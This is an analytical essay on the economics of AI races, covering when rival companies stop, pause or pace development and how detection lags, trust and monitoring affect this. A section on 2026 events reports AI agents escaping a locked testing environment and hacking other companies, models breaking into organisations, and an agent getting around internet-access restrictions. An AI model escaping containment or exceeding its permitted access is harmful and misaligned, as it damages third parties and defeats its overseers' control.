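A company that stops second keeps developing its technology until it learns that its rival has stopped. It always does better than the company that stopped first, because its technology is more advanced and both faced the same danger in the meantime. Stopping together is best, since the danger ends at once, but a company can't be sure that its rival is actually stopping.

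With a lag of 10 years, stopping first is worse than racing forever. If each company expects the other to race until it hears news, neither stops, and a disaster is certain sooner or later. In this example, endless racing is stable if the average lag is more than about 6.7 years. This threshold is (λ − α + β)/(rα), where α is the 20% gain from a company's own progress and β is the 10% loss from its rival's. A higher disaster rate makes racing forever less attractive and so raises the threshold, to about 13 years at a rate of 50% a year.

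With a shorter lag, both companies eventually stop, but each may wait for the other to stop first. The same waiting game can delay the first investment in a new technology, except that here the companies do dangerous work while they wait. Faster detection shortens the wait because it reduces what a company gains by stopping second, while each extra month of joint racing is as dangerous as before. Fudenberg and Koh find that if detection is fast enough, the expected overrun shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

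### How much trust it takes to stop

A company may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that each company is either rational or a "crazy" type that races forever. They define trust as the probability a company assigns to its rival being rational.

The two companies can stop on a date they both expect, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. These options require different amounts of trust.

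In the same example with an average lag of four years, a company can stop on the expected date or secretly carry on until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If the rival is rational and stops on the date, stopping is worth 6.67 and waiting for proof is worth 5.33, so the company gains 1.33 by stopping. If the rival never stops, stopping is worth 1.82 and racing is worth 2.86, so the company loses 1.04 by stopping. The company should therefore stop only if the chance that its rival is rational is at least 1.04/(1.04 + 1.33), or 44%.

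If no date is expected, a company that stops first gets 3.33 against a rational rival, which races until the news arrives. This is only 0.48 more than it would get if both raced forever. The possible loss is still 1.04, so stopping first is worthwhile only if there is at least a 69% chance that the rival is rational.

When trust is below 44%, both companies race forever. Between 44% and 69%, they either stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 69%, a company is willing to stop first even if its rival would otherwise keep racing, which makes endless racing less likely.

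The next table shows how the two requirements change with the lag.

| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop on an expected date | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 44% | 69% |
| 2.5 years | 50% | 51% |
| 1 year | 66% | 33% |
| 1 month | 95% | 22% |

With faster detection, a company loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each company is more tempted to carry on past the expected date. But faster detection also helps a company that stops first, because its rival responds sooner.

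Better monitoring can make a race harder to stop before making it easier. Suppose each company thinks there is a 47% chance that the other is rational. If monitoring has a four-year lag, they can stop together. If the lag falls to 2.5 years, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, but neither trusts the other enough to stop first, so they race forever. If it falls to one year, a company is willing to stop first.

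The harmful range in this example runs from about 3.1 years down to 2.2, and rivals in AI would probably notice a complete stop sooner than that. But whether a lag is long or short depends on how fast the technology moves. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, with faster progress, a much higher disaster rate and trust of only 8%, the harmful range runs from about 2.3 years down to seven months.

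Even high trust doesn't guarantee that the companies stop. With a one-year lag and trust of 47%, the chance that two rational companies both race forever could be as high as 31%. With trust of 80%, it is below 2%.

Trust also has to be justified. In the model, disaster is certain if either company is the type that never stops, even if the other stops at once. If each company really has a 47% chance of being rational, the chance that both are is only 22%.

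### Pauses that can end

In an August revision of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh justify the assumption that stopping is permanent by citing the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. That reasoning fits a company that closes its research programme better than one that delays its next model by a few months. Their September 2026 paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, lets companies slow down, pause and restart whenever they like.

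The September model also includes progress in safety. A company can develop its technology at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), while safety research, or society's wider preparedness, advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is danger only while the more advanced company's technology is further along than safety research. If that company pauses, the danger continues until safety research catches up, because the company still has technology that nobody knows how to make safe.

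Two level companies that have just reached the safety line can keep to it by "pacing", which means developing at speed g. Each company's profit then grows at g(α − β) a year with no danger. If both race, profit grows at α − β but they face a disaster rate of λ. The two courses are worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) for pacing and 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) for racing,

in multiples of current yearly profit. Pacing is better when

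λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth that the companies give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, pacing is better if the disaster rate beyond the line is above 5% a year. At 8%, with interest at 15% as before, pacing is worth 10 and racing 7.7. (If the danger rises with distance from the line, the test uses the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.)

Below 5%, either company would break away from joint pacing. Above 5%, pacing is an equilibrium because a company that breaks away sets off a race, which leaves it worse off. The threat to race is believable, unlike the one in Schelling's example, because racing is the best response to a rival that will race whatever happens.

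But that also means it is an equilibrium for both companies to race unless λ is above (1 − g)α, which is 10% a year here. When λ is between 5% and 10%, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

Suppose one company has just reached the safety line, half a year ahead of the follower, and the disaster rate beyond the line is 8%. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research while the follower keeps racing, the follower catches up in a year. The leader's payoff depends on what happens then.

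| What the leader does | What happens after the follower catches up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races at once | It never does | 7.7 |
| Slows down | Both pace | 9.5 |
| Slows down | Both race | 7.5 |

The leader gains by slowing down only if it expects the follower to pace once they are level. If the disaster rate were 12%, however, slowing down for a year would be worth 6.0 to the leader even if both then raced, compared with 5.9 for racing at once, because a safe year would be worth more than keeping the lead. Only a leader can secure such a year, because if the companies were level and one slowed down, the other would cross the safety line anyway.

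### Why the leader may run ahead and then pause

In the equilibrium with pacing, the follower races until it catches up with the leader. Only the most advanced technology creates danger, so the follower can do this without increasing the danger.

The leader has a harder choice. If the danger jumps to a fixed level as soon as the technology crosses the safety line, the leader does best either to slow down at once or to race forever. But if the danger rises gradually with distance from the line, the first steps beyond it carry little risk. The leader may then go a little further to earn more from its lead, and pause before the danger gets too high. While it waits, the follower catches up and safety research makes the technology safe again. Both companies then pace.

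The leader can also go so far that pausing is no longer worthwhile. In the example with an 8% disaster rate, two level companies that have raced for more than about 2.3 years beyond the safety line would rather carry on than pause. At that point, safety research would need another 2.3 years to catch up, and the companies would face the danger throughout without any growth in profit. Restraint would have been the better choice at the start, even though the yearly danger was the same.

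### Progress that the rival cannot see

In another version of the September model, a company's newest system becomes visible to its rival only when the company deploys it, after a fixed delay. A company that has promised to pace can then race in secret for the whole delay. With g at 0.5, a year of hidden racing gives it a lead of half a year. The rival can race in response, but since both have the same top speed, it can't catch up.

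The longer the delay, the more a company gains by cheating. The table shows the longest delay at which joint pacing is still an equilibrium in this example.

| Disaster rate beyond the safety line | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 5.2% | 5 months |
| 5.5% | 12 months |
| 6% | 26 months |
| 8% | 8 years |

Pacing fails if the rate is below 5%, no matter how short the delay, but it can last through any delay if the rate is 10% or higher. Hidden progress is therefore most harmful when pacing is only slightly better than racing. When the danger is greater, a company has more to lose by starting a race that its rival will eventually join.

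Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow it. In their model, faster detection helps because a company that sees its rival cheat can start racing again. In the July model, stopping is permanent, so faster detection can tempt a company to wait until it sees its rival stop.

The September model probably understates the problem of secrecy because it assumes that a system creates danger only after the company deploys it. If a system could escape control or help thieves while still in internal use, a company could endanger its rival before the rival knew the system existed.

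### More rivals, uncertain danger and unequal speed

The July result for perfect observation also holds for more than two companies. When one stops at the limit, the others see it, and each knows that the rest will follow. But detection and trust are harder with more companies. If a company has four rivals and thinks each is 80% likely to stop, the chance that all four will stop is only 41%, assuming their decisions are independent.

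More rivals may also raise the danger itself. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* studies companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of companies, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In Gan's model of three companies, when one adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow down only part of the way to that pace, and the danger falls by much less than under a rule that bound them all.

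A more serious weakness is that both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that the companies know how dangerous the technology is. If one company in the first example, where the disaster rate is 0.05t, believes the rate is only half that, it will carry on until year 8. The other company knows the true rate, but it can't end the danger by stopping in year 4, so it does better to keep up until the more optimistic company stops. By year 8, the chance of disaster is 80%, compared with 33% if both had judged the rate correctly and stopped in year 4.

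The companies also count only their own lost profits, so even if they jointly decide to stop in year 2, they accept a 10% chance of a disaster that could harm everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies counted wider losses.

The July model also assumes that the danger ends when development does. If the technology stays dangerous after everyone has stopped, stopping only keeps the danger from growing. The cost of carrying on is then the yearly rise in the disaster rate, divided by the sum of the interest rate and the current disaster rate. Greater danger can therefore prolong the race, because it leaves a company with less of a future to protect. Suppose the disaster rate is rising by one percentage point a year and interest is 5%. Another year of progress costs a company 20% of its value if there is no danger yet, but only 5% if the disaster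 rate is already 15%.

Finally, both models give the companies the same top speed, so a leader that keeps racing never loses its lead. But a follower that can easily copy the leader may be faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries, one ahead of the other, and finds that the leader can pause alone for at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it. In this model, a pause of that length cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, nearly as low as the 27% if both countries pause for a year.

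A mutual pause can last longer because the gap between the countries stays the same. A 24-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7% if the danger ends when the first country completes its AI. If the danger continues until the follower completes its own, the chance is still 79%.

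## Whether the leader in AI gains from an early unconditional move

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies hold back when each expects the other to do the same. A leader could also act regardless of what its rivals do, by speeding up its research, releasing its best system early or slowing down. Each move gives rivals different reasons to respond.

### Speeding up

A leader that is clearly ahead may persuade its followers to give up. Suppose a leader needs 10 more months to finish a technology and a follower needs 11. They work at the same speed, and each spends $2 million a month. The first to finish earns $100 million and the other earns nothing. A follower that keeps going would spend $20 million before losing, so it should stop at once, even though it is only a month behind. The leader can then choose its own pace, as long as it could speed up again if the follower came back.

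Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors in 1983, and Christopher Harris and John Vickers in 1985, studied how followers can become discouraged. Fudenberg and Koh point out that in these older models, research never causes a disaster that harms both sides.

The follower in the example gives up only because it is certain to lose and losing pays nothing. It would keep going if it had more than about a 20% chance of overtaking the leader, through luck or a better idea. It would also keep going with no chance of winning if finishing second earned $30 million, because finishing would cost only $22 million. In AI, the lead has passed from company to company, and those behind still have customers, so a visible lead is unlikely to make them quit.

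In Gan's model, a company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, and each rival has about 22%. The year's gap reduces the proportional gain from arriving a month earlier by about 6% for the followers and about 16% for the leader, so the followers have more reason to hurry. These figures depend on how much Gan assumes a head start is worth.

Falling behind may also make people more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also took their opponent's earlier choices into account. A company's managers have more at stake than people in an experiment, but if they react the same way, a leader that shows off its lead could make its rivals less careful,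 which is the opposite of what it would want.

The other argument for speeding up is that a lead gives the leader time for safety research. The leader could race to the point where AI becomes dangerous, then stop and study its system until the follower reaches the same point. The table shows what this achieves under four assumptions, in months from today.

| | Leader gets there | Follower gets there | Months the leader can pause |
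|---|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps its normal pace | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Leader speeds up, follower doesn't react | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| Leader speeds up, follower copies it or races harder | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| Leader speeds up, follower loses heart | 18 | 36 | 18 |

If the leader really does stop, the total time for safety research depends only on when the follower arrives. Speeding up doesn't add to that time unless it slows the follower, but it does give researchers longer with an advanced system, which is valuable if they can't learn much from weaker ones. If the follower copies the leader or races harder, researchers gain one month with the advanced system but lose five months of research time overall.

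*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Bessent justified speed by what he expected China to do, but American companies also race one another, so his remark doesn't show that Chinese progress caused them to speed up.

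A leader may also find it hard to stop after committing to speed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements run for years. Commitments this large, visible and hard to reverse are the kind most likely to discourage rivals. But investors expect a return on that money, which makes it harder for the company to pause later and use its lead to work on safety.

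Speeding up still makes sense for a leader that cares mainly about profit or power and has good evidence that its lead will keep growing. RAND warns that governments can overreact to a temporary lead or miss one that is becoming permanent. Followers now catch up with released AI models within months, so a leader that speeds up can't count on keeping what it gains.

### Releasing early

The first company to release a system may win customers who then find it hard to switch, and other companies may build products around it. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint marked as preliminary, Qi (2026) models two companies whose AI improves the longer they develop it. The first to release gets a fixed market share, α, of more than half, and the other gets the rest.

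Suppose a system reaches 63% of its maximum quality after one year and 86% after two, and the interest rate is 10%. A company with no rival would release after 29 months. With a rival, each company wants to release slightly before the other, as in the preemption games of Fudenberg and Tirole. This pushes the first release earlier until releasing first is worth no more than waiting until month 29 and taking the smaller share.

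| First company's market share | Date of first release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, no rival | Month 29 | 91% |
| 60% | Month 9 | 51% |
| 70% | Month 5 | 32% |

When releasing first brings a bigger advantage, the first company releases a worse product earlier. It still ends up no better off than the second company.

The model exaggerates the case for haste because market shares depend only on the order of release. When the first company gets 70% of the market, the second releases a product almost three times as good and still gets only 30%. In practice, many pioneers have lost their customers to a better product. The model also assumes that longer development always makes a system safer. This makes sense when the time is spent testing and fixing faults, but longer development can also make a system more capable, and a more capable system can do more harm.

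In Qi's model, the second company also learns nothing from the first. Suppose going first brings a 70% share. If the second company learned enough from the first release to earn 50% more, the first release would move from month 5 to month 8, because coming second would be less bad.

Followers learn from AI releases through distillation or by studying published parameters. Open models repeatedly close the gap within months, a pattern that oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, compares to a rubber band. A leader that releases early therefore earns money from its lead but also helps followers catch up.

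The race could even slow down if followers could learn everything the leader knows. Gan considers an ideal case in which every company immediately publishes everything it discovers about making AI more capable. No company can then get ahead, so none gains by hurrying, and each slows to the pace that would be best for all of them. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some findings, so they can still get ahead. Gan also doesn't consider that foreign rivals can read what the companies publish.

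Releasing early makes the most sense for a leader if customers will stay and the release reveals little. If followers are close to a similar system, waiting protects few secrets and may lose customers. If the leader is well ahead, it can often keep developing and release when a rival is about to, an option it gives up by releasing early regardless of what rivals do.

### Slowing down whatever rivals do

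In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn give a reason for a company to slow down first. Each company in their model divides limited resources between speed, which helps it reach AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but takes time. A disaster harms all of them, whichever company causes it. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the researchers work, a company that convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too.

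In a simpler example, companies A and B each divide their resources between speed and safety. A's chance of being first is its share of their combined speed. A company that puts 30% of its resources into speed has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. Winning safely is worth 100, and losing or a disaster is worth nothing.

| A puts into speed | B puts into speed | A expects | B expects | Chance of disaster |
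|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, no commitment | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 28% | 32% | 33.7 | 36.3 | 30% |
| 10% | 23% | 27.1 | 53.7 | 19% |
| 10%, by agreement | 10% | 45.0 | 45.0 | 10% |

When A slows down, B becomes more likely to win. B then has more to lose if its own AI is unsafe, so it slows down too. Their speeds are strategic complements, like the prices in the earlier example of two firms.

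A gains slightly from a small cut. It loses from a large one, because it then wins so rarely that B's caution doesn't make up for it. B gains more than A in both cases, so each would rather the other slowed down first. An agreement is much better for both than anything A can achieve alone.

The commitment also has to be believable. If A cut its speed to 28% but B stayed at 33%, A would expect 32.9, less than it started with. Once B had slowed down, A would gain by going back to almost 33%. A company that can quietly break its promise therefore gives its rivals little reason to respond.

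Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues claim only that commitments can improve outcomes in some environments, and UChicago Harris says companies benefit "sometimes". The number of companies also matters. When there are so many that each expects AGI to leave it worse off, they still race, because each thinks its rivals will impose the danger on it anyway.

In Gan's model, rivals respond more weakly. Three companies each start by using 50% of their computing power for research that makes AI more capable. One then cuts its share to 0.06%, the level that would be best if all three adopted it. The other two cut theirs only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the drop to 6% that would follow if all three made the same cut. The company that slows down gives up almost any chance of the prize.

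Rivals in Gan's model could even speed up. When one of three companies drops out of contention, each of the others has about a 1/2 chance of winning instead of 1/3, so it has more to lose in a disaster, which is a reason to slow down. But the contest is also more even, so an extra month's head start makes a bigger difference. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times what a company keeps without winning, and in that case the rivals slow down. By the same formula, they would speed up if the prize were worth less than what a company keeps without winning.

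Whether rivals follow a company that slows down therefore depends on what they stand to win and lose, which nobody has measured for AI companies. A slowdown may still be worthwhile for a company that cares about the danger to everyone, since a 57% risk is better than a 75% risk, but it is much harder to justify to shareholders.

### Slowing too soon

Some people who want AI development to be more careful think the most careful company should not slow down first. They argue that if it does, less careful companies will build the most dangerous systems, and the careful company will have used up its lead by the time a pause would do the most good.

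In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders halted. A leader that paused for a year now would have no lead left for a later pause. In Gan's model, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month race. On those assumptions, a leader should save its pause for the end.

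But researchers can also use an early pause to learn things that make later systems safer. Following the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The best time to pause therefore depends partly on how much research on today's systems will help with tomorrow's. An early pause protects every later stage if that research helps a lot, but mostly wastes the lead if researchers can learn little until dangerous systems exist.

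A company also can't always save its lead for later. If followers stay four months behind because they copy each new model, a leader that doesn't use its lead this year will still be only four months ahead next year. The argument for waiting is strongest when the lead is growing or rivals can't easily copy the leader's models.

It also leaves out how a pause might change people's minds. A company that gives up income because it thinks its technology is dangerous gives stronger evidence of that belief than one that warns of the danger but keeps building. Other companies might stay in the race, but governments might act sooner. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A costly pause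 would be harder to dismiss than a public statement, although its political effect is even less predictable than its effect on rivals.

### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its own safety measures fell behind, regardless of what its rivals did. The company dropped the promise in February 2026. Qi quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

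Dropping the promise left Anthropic free to keep up with its rivals but did some damage to its reputation for caution. Kaplan predicted that rivals would have continued through a pause, but Anthropic's decision is little evidence of how they would have responded to one.

In June, Anthropic called for a pause mechanism that would bind companies worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July, employees of several leading companies asked the US government, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international way of slowing AI development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories asked for joint action because they thought competition stopped any company from slowing down alone.

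Supporting the letter didn't commit either company to slowing down, so they gave up little. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording, so its endorsement wasn't simply a response to the letter.

OpenAI did pause some of its training that summer. In July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said that this accident forced OpenAI to pause. The pause didn't depend on what its rivals did. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped, for two weeks, the training meant for its next products, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it was still among the leaders after the pause.

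Anthropic said on 31 August that it too had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It may have been responding to its rival's pause, but it had also disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations, which would explain the pause just as well.

In late September OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up more with this decision than with the pause, since it delayed a finished product. Two days after the report, Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon. Google must have been developing it since long before then, so the timing is not evidence that OpenAI's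 restraint encouraged Google or failed to slow it down.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, combined conditional and unconditional moves. Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals did. Amodei also called for companies and countries to coordinate their pace, which depends on others taking part. Gan reports that he thought slowing down could allow a year or two for safety work. But *Who Can Say No?* notes that he expected the need to stay ahead of China to limit any slowdown, and thought the stronger forms of global agreement were unlikely.

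Altman agreed and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. He was answering Amodei's proposal directly, which is stronger evidence of a response than timing alone. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to reassure the public after the Hugging Face attack, and its pledge doesn't guarantee that it will let the evaluators in. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also expressed support for pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

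The evaluators' pledge opens a company to scrutiny without requiring it to slow down, so a rival can match it with little competitive disadvantage. A company that matches such a pledge would not necessarily match a pause that put it at a serious disadvantage. Still, the pledge could make a later agreement easier, because companies can hold back more confidently if someone independent can see what their rivals are doing.

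### Whether the leader could cover instead

A leader could choose its pace in response to its rivals, as the leading boat in a race does, instead of committing to a speed in advance. It would slow down while its rivals were far behind or also holding back, and speed up if they threatened to overtake it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader lets the follower catch up. A leader that covers tries to stay ahead, so it has to start again before the follower catches up.

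How long the leader can hold back depends on its lead and how quickly it can react. Suppose it pauses completely, learns of its rival's progress three months late, and needs two months to restart. To avoid being overtaken, it has to order the restart by the time the lead it observes has shrunk to five months. If it begins 12 months ahead and the rival keeps racing at the leader's former speed, this happens in month 10, and the leader is working again in month 12, just as the rival draws level. To keep any lead, it has to order the restart earlier. A leader that is only four months ahead can't safely pause at all, because its rival could overtake it before it had reacted.

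A partial slowdown is easier to reverse than a complete stop. The leader can move some of its chips from research to serving customers or improving safety, where they remain useful, then move them back if a rival speeds up. In Gan's model, a company that cuts research from 50% to 25% of its computing power takes 22 months to finish instead of 18. The delay is fairly short because the company's total computing power keeps growing. But customer contracts could prevent the leader from moving the chips back quickly.

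Something like this already happens with products. In December 2025, as Qi describes, Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests. Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI, which moved staff and money from other planned products to compete with Gemini. OpenAI could respond because it already had people and computing power to redirect. But a leader that responds this way to every move by a rival may also copy the rival's haste.

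The leader could use the same method to slow a race by promising to hold back as long as its rivals do. Qi finds that companies can sustain a voluntary delay if each can see what the others are doing and detect a broken promise. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that companies agree beforehand to pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. Unlike a unilateral promise to pause, such an agreement doesn't require the leader to give up its lead while everyone else continues.

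Rivals in the nuclear arms race eventually accepted this kind of checking. *Who Can Say No?* cites the 1987 agreement that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites. AI companies would need to reveal more than their finished products, because a rival may be using a much better system internally.

A leader might want to keep such a system for itself and release it only when a rival catches up. This protects its market share, but an unreleased system can still harm others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing.

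## Whether a follower in AI can safely wait

If a leader keeps its best system to itself, its followers can't be sure how far behind they are. A follower that doesn't want to race can still wait in three ways. It can buy AI after others have built it, keep building but let the leader try each new approach first and copy what works, or stop building AI.

A follower that adopts other companies' models depends on them to sell it good ones. A follower that copies may be too late, and one that stops has to accept whatever the winner does.

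### A test for waiting to copy

A follower can safely wait to copy if

detection lag + catch-up time < time to a decisive advantage.

All three times relate to a single breakthrough by the leader. The last is the time from that breakthrough until the follower can no longer contest the leader's position.

Suppose the follower learns of the breakthrough after 2 months and needs another 4 months to match it. If the leader needs 12 months to make its advantage decisive, the follower draws level with 6 months to spare. If the leader needs only 4 months, the follower is 2 months too late. In that case the follower would need to catch up faster as well as detect the breakthrough sooner, because even if it learned of the breakthrough immediately, it would have no time to spare.

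The four-month figure is close to some of the lags researchers have measured for open models, but those lags start on the day a company releases a model. If the leader first uses its model in secret for eight months, the follower has no margin even when the leader needs 12 months.

The time to a decisive advantage is the hardest of the three to estimate. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line. If that is right, there may be no decisive advantage to reach, and a follower could fall behind for a while and recover.

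How long a follower can safely wait also depends on whether it has nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors disagree about what makes the race dangerous, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons. The attacker could never rehearse such a strike realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep their controls off computer networks. On this view, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI may lose money and influence but is still safe from invasion, a protection that companies and states without nuclear weapons lack.

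Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. If a government wrongly believes that its rival is months from a decisive advantage, it may race or attack when it could have waited.

### When nobody knows how long there is

A follower that is unsure how long the leader needs should not plan around the average. Suppose the follower needs six months, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the leader needs 12 months and a 20% chance that it needs four. The average is 10.4 months, well above six, but waiting still has a 20% chance of failing.

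Suppose also that waiting saves $10 billion compared with racing, and that letting the leader gain a decisive advantage would cost the follower $100 billion. The follower could spend $4 billion of the saving on watching the leader more closely and keeping chips and staff ready, which would cut its detection lag to 1 month and its catch-up time to 2 months. Suppose finally that racing would also prevent a decisive advantage. The table gives amounts in billions of dollars.

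| What the follower does | Saving | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits, and needs 6 months to draw level | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Waits, but stays ready to draw level in 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

With these numbers, staying ready is worthwhile if the chance that the leader needs only four months is above 4%. If the leader might need only two months, even a follower that is ready could be too late. It would then have to weigh that risk against the downsides of racing, including any added danger of a disaster that harms both sides.

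To stay ready, a follower mainly needs chips and people. In RAND's model of a lasting lead, a data centre takes at least 15 months to build. A follower that has sold its chips and can't rent others would need at least 17 months, including the detection lag, and would be too late even if the leader needed 12 months to secure a lasting lead. A follower could instead keep its chips, use them to serve customers, and move them to research when the leader makes a breakthrough. Keeping researchers may be harder, because the best ones may not want to work for a company that has chosen to come second.

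The follower may also find copying harder in future. If the leader kept its best model to itself, and that raised the catch-up time from 4 months to 11, the follower would need 13 months in all. It would also have to respond early, because in RAND's simulations late measures rarely stopped a lead that AI research was widening.

### Buying AI instead of building it

Saa-Requejo and a co-author argue in a blog post, *The smart second mover*, that Europe should stop trying to catch up with the United States and China in building the most advanced models. Europe's energy costs are two to three times higher than America's, and building permits are hard to get. But it has a large market, skilled workers and strong industries, such as cars, drugs and machinery, that could gain a lot from using AI. They compare Europe's position to that of Germany and the United States in the nineteenth century,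 when Britain was ahead.

The post doubts that the companies building models will keep most of the profits. If several sell similar models, competition will push prices down, and the companies that use AI best may gain more. Europe should therefore adopt AI quickly and make sure its suppliers keep competing.

To speed up adoption, the post proposes looser AI rules for manufacturing and health care, tax breaks for companies that build AI into their work, and shared industrial and medical data. It also recommends that EU countries try different ways of teaching people about AI and compare the results. To protect competition, it proposes requiring suppliers to use standard connections and let customers take their data elsewhere. The EU has already made banks open their systems to other financial companies, which helped new competitors enter the market.

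Competition matters a lot to an adopter. Suppose the best model is worth 100 a year to a factory, and any supplier can provide a model at a price of 10. The most the best supplier can charge depends on what else the factory could use.

| The factory's best alternative | Highest price it would pay | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| An equally good model | 10 | 90 |
| A weaker model, worth 70 | 40 | 60 |
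| The weaker model, with a switching cost of 20 | 60 | 40 |
| None | 100 | 0 |

The last column also shows what the factory would have left if the best supplier refused to sell to it. A weaker model therefore protects the factory even if the factory never uses it. Standard connections lower the cost of switching. But the post also recommends that companies build AI deeply into their work, which could raise that cost again if they design everything around one supplier's model.

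Saa-Requejo and his co-author recognise that Europe could pay most of its gains to a few foreign companies. They cite hotels as a warning, since these pay a booking platform fees of up to 30%. A reader replied that such platforms had also helped small hotels fill their rooms. Both can be true, since an adopter can gain from a technology while its supplier gains more. The post's more hopeful examples are Spotify and SAP, which built large businesses on systems that other companies controlled.

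A bigger risk for a follower is losing access to foreign models. The EU can set rules for companies that sell models in Europe, but it can't force them to sell there or stop a foreign government from banning exports. If the best suppliers are all in one country, a single decision by that country's government could cut off all of them, however much they compete with one another.

European companies could then use open models, which are usually some months behind the best. Most factories could tolerate that delay, but perhaps not a country that needed to defend itself against cyberattacks. The companies would also need computers to run the models. According to the post, it is acceptable for Europe not to host data centres, but without them Europe could lose both the best models and the open models it would fall back on. Adoption is much safer for a country that has enough chips to run an open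 model than for one that rents everything from abroad.

### Stopping from behind

A follower that stays close enough to copy the leader may protect itself but increase the danger to everyone, because it leaves the leader little time to pause. The 2025 forum post *Pause from behind losing heroically* argues that a follower with no chance of winning should visibly stop. The leader could then slow down and make its AI safer without falling behind.

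The follower's case for stopping depends on four conditions. First, the follower can't catch up if both sides keep their present speeds. Second, the leader won't slow down enough out of caution for the follower to overtake it. Third, the follower would rather lose and survive than have AI take over. Fourth, coming second brings no reward worth continuing for, because the first side to reach some critical level of AI will control the world.

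If the follower pauses, the leader should pause too, as long as it would know if the follower restarted, could then restart in time to stay ahead, and expects no new method that would let the follower overtake it.

A follower can have good reason to stop without being confident that the leader will pause in response. Suppose the leader's AI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, and a pause would cut this to 25%. If there is a one in three chance that the leader responds by pausing, stopping reduces the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points on average, and a follower that was certain to lose the race gives up nothing by stopping.

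In practice, a follower usually has some chance of winning. Suppose it values winning safely at 100 and a disaster at 0, and whoever wins without pausing has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. The table shows how likely the leader must be to pause for the follower to gain by stopping.

| Follower's chance of winning if it races | Losing safely is worth 60 | Losing safely is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
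| 0% | Any chance is enough | Any chance is enough |
| 5% | 13% | 80% |
| 20% | 53% | Stopping never pays |

The argument for stopping is therefore strong for a follower with no chance of winning, but it weakens quickly if the follower has even a small chance. Few of the main competitors in AI would accept that they can't win, though better information might persuade some of them. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites earlier work in which competitors who learn that they are far behind give up on winning, which lowers the risk. But competitors who learn that they are close may take more risks.

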